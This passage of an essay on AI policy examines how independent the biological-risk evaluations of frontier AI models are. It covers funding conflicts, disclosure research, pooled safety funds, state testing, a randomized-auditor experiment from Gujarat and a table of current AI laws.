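Some observers welcome the companies' support because less would often get done without it. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins discussed a US program that lends computing power and AI models to researchers. Congress had not fully funded the program, so she considered it practical for the government to work with technology companies. A ban on all such money could cost the field much of its funding, so narrower remedies are more useful.

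Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't remove bias. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more if they had disclosed this incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

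**Separate divisions**, like SecureBio's, work against direct pressure but do little about fees or access to models.

Evaluators need **the right to publish** their findings, but they may hesitate to use it if the developer can exclude them from the next round of testing. Developers could promise them access to several future models in advance, whatever they find. In biology, someone must also be able to withhold details that would help an attacker, and a government institute would be a better choice for this than the developer or a board that includes funders.

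Pooled funding makes it harder for one company to punish a critic. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors, chose its latest recipients from over 100 proposals. The Meridian Institute, a separate organization, managed the fund at first.

A funding pool is more independent of the industry as a whole if a government body chooses the recipients. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is for work on keeping AI systems under control, not for biology, but the same arrangement could fund biological evaluations.

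**State testing** is more independent, because a government evaluator doesn't need a developer's money. Hopkins wants CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-level risks, as developers already tend to do, rather than run dozens of expensive tests for every possible biological harm. Running fewer tests would also make it affordable to have a second team repeat the important ones. But governments have their own interests. The Trump administration, for example, wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China's.

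Sacks opposes mandatory testing before release. He calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licenses, and predicts long delays that would help China. Delay is a real drawback, and a small developer could bear it less easily than OpenAI. But without such tests, the public has to rely more on what the companies say about their own models, and Sacks himself thinks they exaggerate. According to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, he said in September 2026 that the companies were mainly responsible for safety and that "If you can't control it, then don't do it," but someone still has to determine whether they can control it.

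#### Outside audits and the law

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides unusually direct evidence on audits from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

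In a similar system for AI, developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would assign evaluators at random and have a second team check some of the results. Few organizations can test models for biological risk, so the body would have few to choose from. The second team's check would also be less conclusive than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two honest teams may disagree about how much a chatbot would help a novice. Even so, developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or drop a harsh one.

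Current law mostly requires companies to publish their own rules.

| Law | Main duty | In effect from | Compulsory independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it | January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish a similar framework | January 1, 2027 | No |
| European Union, AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them and reduce severe risks | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No |

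Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, publish a summary of it where necessary, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators, though they choose the evaluators themselves. In California, large developers must report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but they don't have to report how much they paid them.
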